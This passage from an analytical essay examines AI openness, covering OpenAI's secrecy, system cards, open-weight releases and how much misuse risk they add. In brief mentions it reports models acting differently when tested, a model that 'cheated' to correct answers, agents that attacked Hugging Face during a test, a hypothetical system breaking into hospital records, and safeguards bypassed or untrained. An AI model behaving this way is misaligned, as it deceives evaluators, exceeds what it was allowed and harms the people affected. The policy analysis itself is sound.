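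Sutskever told Kahn that OpenAI was secretive mainly because it was in "a competitive environment" and did not want rivals to copy its work quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, when models could easily do serious harm. The competitive motive is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's early promise not to keep information private for private benefit. His statement is unusually strong evidence about motive, because a company has little to gain by admitting that its secrecy is mostly commercial.

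In 2019 OpenAI told researchers how GPT-2 worked but initially withheld the model from the public. GPT-4 was available to far more people in 2023, since anyone who paid for ChatGPT could use it. However, OpenAI did not tell researchers how GPT-4 worked and had no plan to publish its weights.

### System cards and later practice

With GPT-4, OpenAI did publish a system card, a document that describes a model's dangerous abilities, the tests that revealed them and the safeguards its developer added. The card reported some of what outside experts found when they tried to make GPT-4 misbehave before its release. OpenAI had earlier released GPT-2 with a shorter model card that warned users about the model's biases. System cards have since become a normal part of a major release.

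A developer can publish a system card without revealing its methods or weights, so this is the easiest form of openness for a company. The card gives outside researchers a good idea of what to look for, but the developer chooses the tests, decides how to describe the results, and may have tested a version that nobody outside the company can use. Solaiman distinguishes the parts of a system that help outsiders assess its risks from those that help them rebuild it. Training data does both, so a company that hides it from competitors also hides it from people who want to know whether the model learned from the test questions.

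Some developers have also become more cautious about publishing ordinary papers. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for some generative AI papers it considered strategically important, and that staff found it harder to get approval to publish. DeepMind had earlier kept Gopher's weights private but described the model at length in a paper. The new rules extended its secrecy from models to ideas, and Bostrom had considered secrecy about ideas harder to defend in the short term.

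*Hello World* introduced a blog for safety research that OpenAI would not otherwise have published, including early ideas that might turn out to be wrong. This fits the charter, in which OpenAI had said it would share less in general but more about safety. Outside experts can use the blog to criticise the company's methods early, but the blog does not let them check how well those methods work on its unreleased models.

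OpenAI has also published the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that the "race to the bottom" was speeding up, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus thought the change showed that competition really governed OpenAI's decisions. They could criticize the change only because OpenAI had disclosed it. The disclosure also revealed in advance how OpenAI might respond to a careless rival, which is useful to anyone trying to arrange an agreement between the two.

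In his April 2026 principles, Altman still called for putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", but none of the five principles commits OpenAI to publishing research or code. He wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles changed, and that he could imagine periods when it would have to give users somewhat less freedom in order to make society more resilient. For OpenAI, openness now mainly means that many people can use its products, which is close to what Sutskever wrote in 2016.

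### When something goes wrong

A system card describes a model at release, so developers need a separate norm for disclosing incidents that happen afterwards. Suppose that Tern, the imaginary office system, breaks into a hospital's patient records while working for a customer. The hospital needs to know within hours so that it can close the security gap and warn its patients. Other developers need to know what Tern did and which safeguard failed, because their own systems might do the same. The public needs a fuller account, preferably checked by somebody outside the company, and this could reasonably take several weeks.

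In computer security, a delay before publication protects users while the software's maker prepares a fix. Tern's developers could use the same argument to leave some technical details out of their public report, but not to delay telling the hospital, which cannot protect itself until it knows. A late warning mainly spares the developer some embarrassment. Incidents are a harder test of a company's openness than papers are, because the company has little to gain from reporting them and may be the only one that knows about them.

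### Safety or competition?

One way to separate developers' motives for withholding information is to ask who could use it. Spammers could have used GPT-2's weights immediately in 2019, so by this test OpenAI had a fairly good safety reason for withholding them. GPT-4's parameter count and carbon footprint would have been useless to spammers in 2023, but a competitor could have estimated from them how much the model cost to build, so the same test points to a mostly commercial reason for OpenAI's silence about them.

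The test is not conclusive, because competitors can be dangerous too. If Bostrom is right about races, a leader that publishes its methods may lose the time it needs to be careful, so it could withhold them for safety even though no criminal could use them. We would then expect it to use its lead to work on safety. Kahn reports that OpenAI spent about six months after GPT-4's initial training making the model safer and easier to use, but this work also made it a better product.

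Keeping a model on the company's servers is just as hard to interpret. Shevlane thought OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API, which let it block harmful requests and charge for access. How a company treats outside researchers is more informative, because it loses few sales by letting a university study its model. OpenAI gave four research teams the full GPT-2 before the public could download it, and it published what they found, including their findings about propaganda. It had no obvious commercial reason to do that, although it had shown the model to journalists before giving it to the researchers.

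## Do today's open-weight developers continue the open AGI programme?

Today's open-weight developers continue part of the programme. They give away trained models far more capable than anything the early projects built, and several say they are working towards general intelligence. But outsiders rarely have a say in how the developers design or train those models. Most of the money comes from companies, which can stop publishing when it no longer suits them.

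### EleutherAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a Discord chat group for people who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3. *EleutherAI* (2022), a history by some of the group's members, describes the early volunteers as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join the chat and take on part of the work, much as a programmer could with OpenCog.

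EleutherAI published the Pile, a large collection of training text, at the end of 2020. It released the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. Stella Biderman, who leads the group, told the US Senate that three of its models had each been the world's largest open-source language model when released. But GPT-NeoX-20B had only about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3, and the group depended on donated computing power to train it.

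EleutherAI gave three reasons for releasing its models:

1. Some safety research needs direct access to a large model, and researchers without much money should be able to do it before such models become truly dangerous. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so models of that size were evidently safe enough to study.
2. Over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed that a fairly simple method worked. Well-funded groups could then build their own, and EleutherAI thought that a very small number of the most dangerous actors would cause nearly all the harm.
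3. Withholding models does not protect people from false information. Troll farms and recommendation algorithms were already a bigger problem, and researchers needed the models to develop defences.

The first reason has held up well, since much research on the inner workings of language models has used EleutherAI's releases. The second is partly right. By one rough estimate, OpenAI's decision not to publish its training code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by only about two months. But a group that can afford to train a model does not need the weights, so releasing them mainly helps people who can't. EleutherAI had to assume that those people would do little harm, and it gave no evidence for this.

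EleutherAI wrote that it would withhold a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what such a system might do. Such limits are hard to set in advance. The largest open-weight models of 2026 have a few trillion parameters, hundreds of times fewer, yet they can do many things that GPT-3 could not.

The members did not all agree, and EleutherAI warned that its post did not cover everyone's views. Leahy's position changed more than once. In 2019, as a student, he tried to replicate GPT-2 and planned to release the result, but people at MIRI persuaded him that releasing it would set a bad precedent. A year later he co-founded EleutherAI. He told VentureBeat that convincing machine-written text would keep getting cheaper whether or not the group released a model, and that the most it could do was give academics access. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture,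 an AI safety company with a policy of keeping potentially dangerous research secret. Other members argued that EleutherAI's models were too far behind the best ones to bring AGI much closer. This is a sensible defence of those releases, but it would not apply to a group whose models had caught up with the best.

EleutherAI also had a different goal from Goertzel's. It took seriously the possibility that larger versions of existing language models could transform the world, but wanted to study that possibility rather than bring it about. It now lists its aims as interpretability and alignment research, public education, and making sure that more than a handful of companies can study these models.

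### Meta's promise and the Muse models

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence, open-source it responsibly and make it widely available. Unlike the early projects, Meta had the money to attempt this. But the word "responsibly" left Meta room to change course, and its releases were already less open than the promise suggested. The licence for its Llama models required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024) offered parts of Chameleon, a model that handles text and images, for research only.

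Zuckerberg was more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote in a letter about "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes it as Meta's first AI model without open weights. Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

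He kept that promise in part, as Meta is publishing weights again but not those of its best models. On 10 August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a personal computer. It also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 within "the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). About nine weeks later it released Muse Spark Open, a version of 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta still offers its stronger Muse Wonder models only through its own services, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026).

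Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Zuckerberg published alongside Glimmer, revives much of the founders' argument. Like Hibbard, Zuckerberg distrusts a small group that would use superintelligence on everyone's behalf, and he expects many powerful AI systems to keep one another in check, as Altman did in 2015. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court while in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today.

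The comparison with lawyers depends on a judge and shared rules, whereas a cyberattack has no judge and the attacker chooses the time and target. Zuckerberg's method also doesn't fully match his goal. Most people would use a personal agent that runs on Meta's computers, with a free version and more computing power for those who pay. That would spread the use of superintelligence widely but leave Meta in control of the service. A critic quoted by Chan and Ortutay (2026) said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, even if they were fully open source.

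### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi

The Chinese company DeepSeek states a purpose closer to that of the early projects. DeepSeek (2026) describes itself as a research company building general artificial intelligence and open-sourcing its leading language models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained the open-sourcing in a 2024 interview with the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr. He thought a closed model gave its owner only a temporary lead because rivals would catch up. He saw a team that kept learning as a company's lasting advantage. He described open-sourcing as more cultural than commercial, and said it earned respect and attracted talented people.

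DeepSeek releases its models under the MIT licence, which is as permissive as Liang's explanation suggests. In October 2026 it also published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models efficiently for customers. Brand and Lambert (2026) write in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that this is the first time they have seen a leading laboratory share such tools. They expect other companies to use them to offer DeepSeek's models more cheaply. A company interested only in short-term profit would probably have kept the software private.

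DeepSeek is much less open about its data. When it released V4 in 2026, it said the larger version was trained on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but it did not name the datasets or say how it had licensed them, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, less than two weeks after making the model available to customers online. The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot claims that it matches or beats the best closed models on some tests. The company also removed cybersecurity material from the training data to make the model less useful to hackers. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* reports that in the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the problems,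 compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data to verify the removal.

The phone maker Xiaomi published a detailed technical report with its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model, along with some of the environments it had used for training. Brand and Lambert say this is rare for a model of that size. Xiaomi also ran a public web page that showed the training as it happened, a little like the webcams Bostrom once suggested.

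### OLMo, gpt-oss and Mistral Large 4

Ai2, the American non-profit that makes OLMo, publishes much more. In November 2025 it released OLMo 3 with its weights, training data, code and copies of the model from different stages of training. An outsider with enough computing power could repeat the whole process or change one step and see what happened. Ai2 wants to make language models easier to study scientifically, so OLMo is not an AGI project either. Its largest version has 32 billion parameters.

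OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. The smaller of its two versions could run on a good laptop. OpenAI allowed almost any use but kept the training data and training code private. Two days after the release, it launched GPT-5, a more capable model, without publishing the weights. OpenAI still aims to build AGI, but gpt-oss was a by-product of that work rather than the company's main system.

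The French company Mistral offered Mistral Large 4 through its own service on 6 October 2026, promised to publish the weights by the end of the month, and did so on the 29th. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model has about a trillion parameters and that Mistral's instructions are for running it on eight graphics processors. Mistral concedes the model could make real cyberattacks easier, but says it refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests. The company also gives selected partners a specialised version for security work.

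| Model | Weights | Training data | Code | Licence | Safety information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | Yes | Published | For training and running it | Apache 2.0 | A discussion of risks in the paper |
| OLMo 3 (Ai2) | Yes, including earlier stages | Published | For training and running it | Apache 2.0 | Test results in the technical report |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Yes | Withheld | For running it | Apache 2.0 | A model card and a paper on deliberate misuse |
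| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | Withheld | For running it | MIT | None in the launch announcement |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Yes | Withheld | For running it | Meta's own, with limits on selling access | A statement that it passed Meta's release criteria |
| Mistral Large 4 | Yes | Withheld | For running it | Modified MIT, with limits on selling access | Mistral's own test results |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Yes | Withheld | For running it | Moonshot's own, with limits on selling access | Moonshot's own cybersecurity test results |

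The two organisations in the table that publish their data, EleutherAI and Ai2, are non-profits that do not set out to build AGI. The companies that do aim to build it release less. They have commercial reasons to hide their data from rivals, and publishing it can also lead to legal trouble. In 2023 the website that hosted the Pile took down part of it, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group.

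But the division is not absolute. Brand and Lambert point out that Nvidia releases most of the data for its Nemotron models. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, and it can sell more of them when more people train and run their own models.

### Who pays, and why

Training a large model costs far more than volunteers can raise, so it matters what the companies that pay for it get in return. Meta earns its money from advertising. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and none of "advertising", although Meta's advertising revenue, $59.36 billion in a single quarter, pays for the computing power he describes. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models was not its business. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI the way its apps depend on Apple's phones.

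Open weights are also a good way for a lagging company to attract users. Chan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If developers build their products on Meta's model, they may stay with Meta later, and rivals will find it harder to charge high prices for similar models.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral sell access to the same models that they give away, so another company could download the weights and offer the same service for less. DeepSeek allows this. Moonshot requires companies that sell access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and take in more than $20 million a year to sign an agreement with it, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Meta set the same threshold for Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending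 on social media*. Mistral asks anyone who wants to sell access to its model to get a separate licence.

These terms hardly affect a university or a small business, but they would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Some of the early AGI projects, including NuPIC and LIDA, also had licences that put conditions on commercial use.

Governments and executives also see open models as a source of national influence. Zuckerberg wants the United States and its allies to lead in open-source AI, and Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* presents Muse Spark Open as an answer to Chinese models. Altman presented gpt-oss as a chance for the world to build on American technology. Companies elsewhere may want models that no foreign supplier can switch off. Supplier restrictions affected Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked it during a test.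 Adnkronos' *Meta* reports that it used a Chinese open-weight model for its defence because the American ones restricted their use in cybersecurity.

### When the reasons change

A company with these motives could still decide not to publish its next model. It has more to lose by helping rivals if it takes the lead, and free copies cost it more revenue if it starts to earn most of its money from selling access. Moonshot is planning a possible stock-market listing in Hong Kong in 2027, and its new shareholders may ask why it gives away its most valuable product.

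Meta has already shown how quickly a company can stop releasing weights. Developers had built many projects on Llama, and some were worried when Meta released Muse Spark without weights. *Life After Llama* called the change a significant loss for them. They could keep using the Llama models they had, but these would slowly fall behind newer ones.

Developers who lose faith in the company behind ordinary open-source software can continue from their own copy, as with LibreOffice. People can also improve an abandoned language model by retraining it, but to build a real successor they would have to find the data and pay for the computing power.

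Governments could also change the incentives. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed that companies get approval before sharing leading AI models abroad. According to Brand and Lambert, open-source technology would get automatic approval under the proposal, but the government would have a system it could tighten later. The same month, the US Department of Homeland Security restricted the use of DeepSeek's models in civilian federal purchasing.

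InfoCom's *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026) reports that Meta says it will set up independent oversight of its decisions about releasing models. If the overseers had real power, they could stop Meta from publishing a dangerous model and make it explain a decision to withhold one. They would be less able to make it fund another open model.

### Is downloading a model a form of shared development?

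Goertzel wanted a large community to help design and build an AGI. Linas Vepstas wrote a pattern matcher that became part of OpenCog, so everyone who used the system got it. A programmer who retrains Muse Spark Open, however, produces a separate model. Meta may learn from the result, but the programmer can't submit an improvement to the original weights the way a contributor submits a change to a program. Meta has already chosen the data, goals and safety training by the time outsiders can see the model.

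Many people also can't take part because they lack the hardware. Meta adapted Muse Spark Open to run on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the model's 816 billion parameters take up 816 gigabytes, which fits in the two computers' combined memory but is far more than most home computers have. The model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each word, but the computers still have to store all of them.

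However, open-weight developers do build on one another's work. Moonshot based the design of its earlier Kimi K2 model closely on DeepSeek's published V3. Nvidia has relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron models. Much of the software that runs these systems, such as vLLM and llama.cpp, is open-source code with many outside contributors. This is probably a larger joint effort than OpenCog ever had, even though nobody coordinates it and most participants compete.

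Unlike customers of a hosted service, users of open weights can also keep and modify a model without the developer's cooperation. In September 2026 DeepSeek began sending all requests for its V4-Pro model to V4.1-Flash, a newer and cheaper one. Customers could no longer get V4-Pro from DeepSeek, but anyone with the weights could keep running it and correct faults that mattered to them.

The early projects fell short of the open ideal too, so it would be unfair to hold today's companies to it. Goertzel and his clients chose most of OpenCog's direction, and relatively few outsiders made major contributions. But OpenCog users could inspect and change nearly all of the system, while Muse and DeepSeek users get a much better system with much less of what went into it. Open weights are a considerable improvement on the early projects for someone who wants to use AI independently of its makers.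 They offer less to someone who agrees with Hibbard that the public should supervise the people building AGI, because developers still decide in private what to train and whether to release it.

EleutherAI came closer to Hibbard's ideal, since outsiders could help build its models and see what went into them. It could do this partly because its models were small enough to train on donated computers. A public body could make this possible for larger models by paying for the computing power and requiring the team to publish its data and code. It would also have to decide in advance when a model would be too dangerous to release, which EleutherAI never had to do.

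## How much misuse risk does an open release add?

An open release adds little risk when criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, and much more when the model can do something that no freely available tool could. In 2025 the best tests, though narrow, suggested that open language models added little to the danger of biological attacks. The evidence on hacking changed during 2026, as open-weight models became able to find flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. Defenders of that software can use the same models.

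### Why general systems are hard to classify

Governments control many dual-use goods, such as certain chemicals and machine tools, by listing which ones need an export licence, and exporters can check their products against the list. A general AI model has no comparable specification, because someone can use the same weights to draft a letter, correct a student's program or look for a security flaw in a hospital's network.

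Often only the user's purpose makes a request harmful. A company that asks a model to find flaws in its own website sends much the same request as a thief would. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that searching for flaws is not in itself misuse, so even a developer who can read every request will struggle to tell the company from the thief.

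A model's abilities can also change after its release, as people retrain it, connect it to a search engine or find better ways to ask it questions. Testing has become harder too. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* describes the report's finding that some models can distinguish a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. It therefore makes more sense to assess one kind of misuse at a time than to label a whole model safe or dangerous.

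### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing research does more to help people misuse it or to help others stop them. Publication helps attackers only if they can apply the knowledge and could not easily have got it another way. It most helps those who can use the knowledge but could not discover it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

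Who an open release helps depends on what the developer releases. A scientific insight mainly helps strong teams, which can write the code themselves. Code helps weaker programmers, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

Defenders gain from publication if they learn something new from it, a remedy exists, and they can get that remedy to everyone at risk. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. Publication therefore tends to help defenders more than attackers, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare.

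Biology is different because scientists may have no remedy. There is still no vaccine for HIV, for example. A paper that explains how to make a dangerous virus could help an attacker immediately and do little to help doctors. The case for publishing is stronger if scientists can develop a treatment reasonably quickly.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that misuse of AI is often hard to defend against because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice. Nobody can patch that habit. A detector might catch some fakes, but it could require surveillance of everyone's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They did not say that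 researchers should withhold all such work, since their analysis left out the other benefits of publishing it.

Even the software example is now less reassuring. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before the updated browser reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an AI model could exploit this interval, called the patch gap. They used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). The model identified the flaws from the published fixes and produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

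These were experiments on one browser, and users are protected from these particular attacks once they have the update. But when a model can do this work cheaply, defenders have less time between disclosure and attack. Software makers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering the update, which would preserve most of the benefit of public code.

### Marginal risk, step by step

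Kapoor and colleagues used the term "marginal risk" for the risk that open models add to the risk from closed models and older technology, such as web search. They examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had incomplete analyses. Those six may have been right about the danger, but they could not show by themselves that open models had increased it.

Their framework has six steps. They applied it in early 2024 to the automated search for software flaws:

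1. Identify the threat. Attackers use a model to find flaws in software. They may be lone hackers, small groups or teams that work for a government, with very different resources.
2. Assess the risk without open models. Attackers already had free tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual input until something breaks. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them.
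3. Describe the existing defences. Companies scan their own code, pay outsiders who report flaws, and build several layers of protection so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had successfully automated this search with an open model. They also doubted that developers of closed models could reliably spot such use.
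5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Researchers had already used language models to improve a popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access than attackers to their own systems.
6. State the assumptions. Defenders would have to keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models must not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection but substantial risk in the creation of sexual images of real people without their consent. People had used open image models to make vast numbers of these images, and several documented incidents had harmed real victims. The models could run on a phone or a laptop, and non-experts could easily use a version adapted to one person's face. Neither conclusion can be applied to open models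 in general.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not compare the added risk with the benefits. It also leaves out unforeseen dangers, and they did not consider AI takeover scenarios.

### When small increments add up

A series of small increases in risk can produce a large one. Suppose every developer may release a model as long as it makes attackers at most 10% more successful than they are with existing models. Each released model then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so after ten releases attackers could be about 2.6 times (1.1^10) as successful as they were at the start, even though every developer followed the rule.

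Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated this problem. Researchers often defended a publication by arguing that someone else would soon publish the same thing, or that it added little to earlier work. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ignore these arguments and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

A defender of the marginal-risk approach can reply that if people can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding a new one would deny the public its benefits and add almost no protection. This is right about a single release, but it is less convincing as a rule for an industry in which a few developers make most of the capable open models and each can cite the others' models to justify its own release. Developers could compare a new model with the best models available today to show what its release adds. They could also compare it with the best models available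 on a fixed date, such as the start of 2024, to show how far all the releases since then have moved the baseline.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the marginal approach but warns that a comparison on release day does not show how much harm a model could do later. Retraining may weaken the model's safeguards, and better reasoning makes misuse more practical. The framework therefore recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. It reserves the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. Risk can also fall after release, for instance if software makers fix the flaws a model can find.

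### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used tasks related to creating a threat and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

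The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below "High" risk in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because of these results.

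This was a demanding test, because few criminals could match OpenAI's training methods. But it measured performance on a computer, and a high score in biology may not help anyone in a laboratory. The comparison with o3 is also imperfect, because OpenAI can block requests to o3 and close accounts, so a criminal might prefer a weaker model without those controls. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since it was judging its own release. The reassuring results do not apply to the more capable open models that developers have released since.

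### A trial in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do dual-use laboratory work. The researchers call it the largest public randomised trial on the subject. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the internet. They registered their analysis plan before learning who had used AI, and independent judges assessed the results.

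The main measure was whether participants completed a whole sequence of laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

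So few people completed the sequence that the trial could have missed an important effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, and a gain of six points would nearly double the success rate. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help.

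The result contrasts with tests of the models alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. A beginner may not know what to ask or be able to carry out good advice by hand. Trained biologists, whom the trial did not study, could have fewer of these difficulties. The trial also did not compare open models with closed ones. If newer models prove more helpful, researchers would still need to learn how often a closed model's safeguards would have stopped the same person.

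### How far behind are open models?

Closed models have usually reached new levels of ability first, so the delay before open models catch up gives defenders time to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this delay at four to seven months for two leading Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a delay of six to ten months.

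AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually required ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2.

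The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably slightly underestimated them. It warned that the figures could not be used to predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April.

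Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. It found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on cybersecurity alone.

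| Estimate | Ability measured | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the table does not show that open models fell further behind on cybersecurity between July and October. Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. But some companies that host open models run them poorly, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

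These estimates suggest how long defenders have before an ability becomes available without the developer's controls, but they don't measure how much harm people will do with it.

### What changed with GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on part of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). These rates are too close to show that either model was better.

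Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that Z.ai had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do by releasing GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it is important to compare their judgement with other people's.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model completed three of the 13 at least once and refused none, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts Irregular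 examined. Tests on familiar code may therefore exaggerate how well a model finds flaws in software it has never seen.

An open model can closely match one closed model and still trail the best. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, worked with AISI to evaluate Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same Chrome benchmark, using a score that gives credit for partial progress towards an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, more than GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

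Even so, the evidence no longer supports the low estimate from 2024. Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence of attackers successfully using open models to search for flaws, and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. In tests, an open model can now do much of this work, and it arrived only a few months after defenders got Mythos Preview. AAP reports that criminals can buy ready-made AI tools on underground markets, but this does not show how many attacks depend on open weights.

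### Why developers cannot take weights back

In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon made them available to everyone. A developer can ask websites to remove a model, but people who already have it can still share copies directly.

Developers also cannot see how people use the copies. The owner of a copy can run it on a private computer, on rented machines or through a company that hosts models, and by default the developer receives none of the requests. Hosting companies know which models they run, so they could agree to watch for some kinds of misuse. This would help most with very large models, which few people can run at home, but a well-funded group could use its own machines. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace, according to a summary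 by IISD, a research institute.

Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the programs that screen requests to a hosted model, and has no account that can be banned. AISI notes that they can often easily undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. People may also weaken these refusals by accident when they retrain the model for ordinary work.

Closed models are not secure either. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. Hosting a model is still safer than releasing its weights, because the company can notice repeated attempts and respond. But a fair estimate of the marginal risk has to compare open weights with closed models whose safeguards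 are imperfect.

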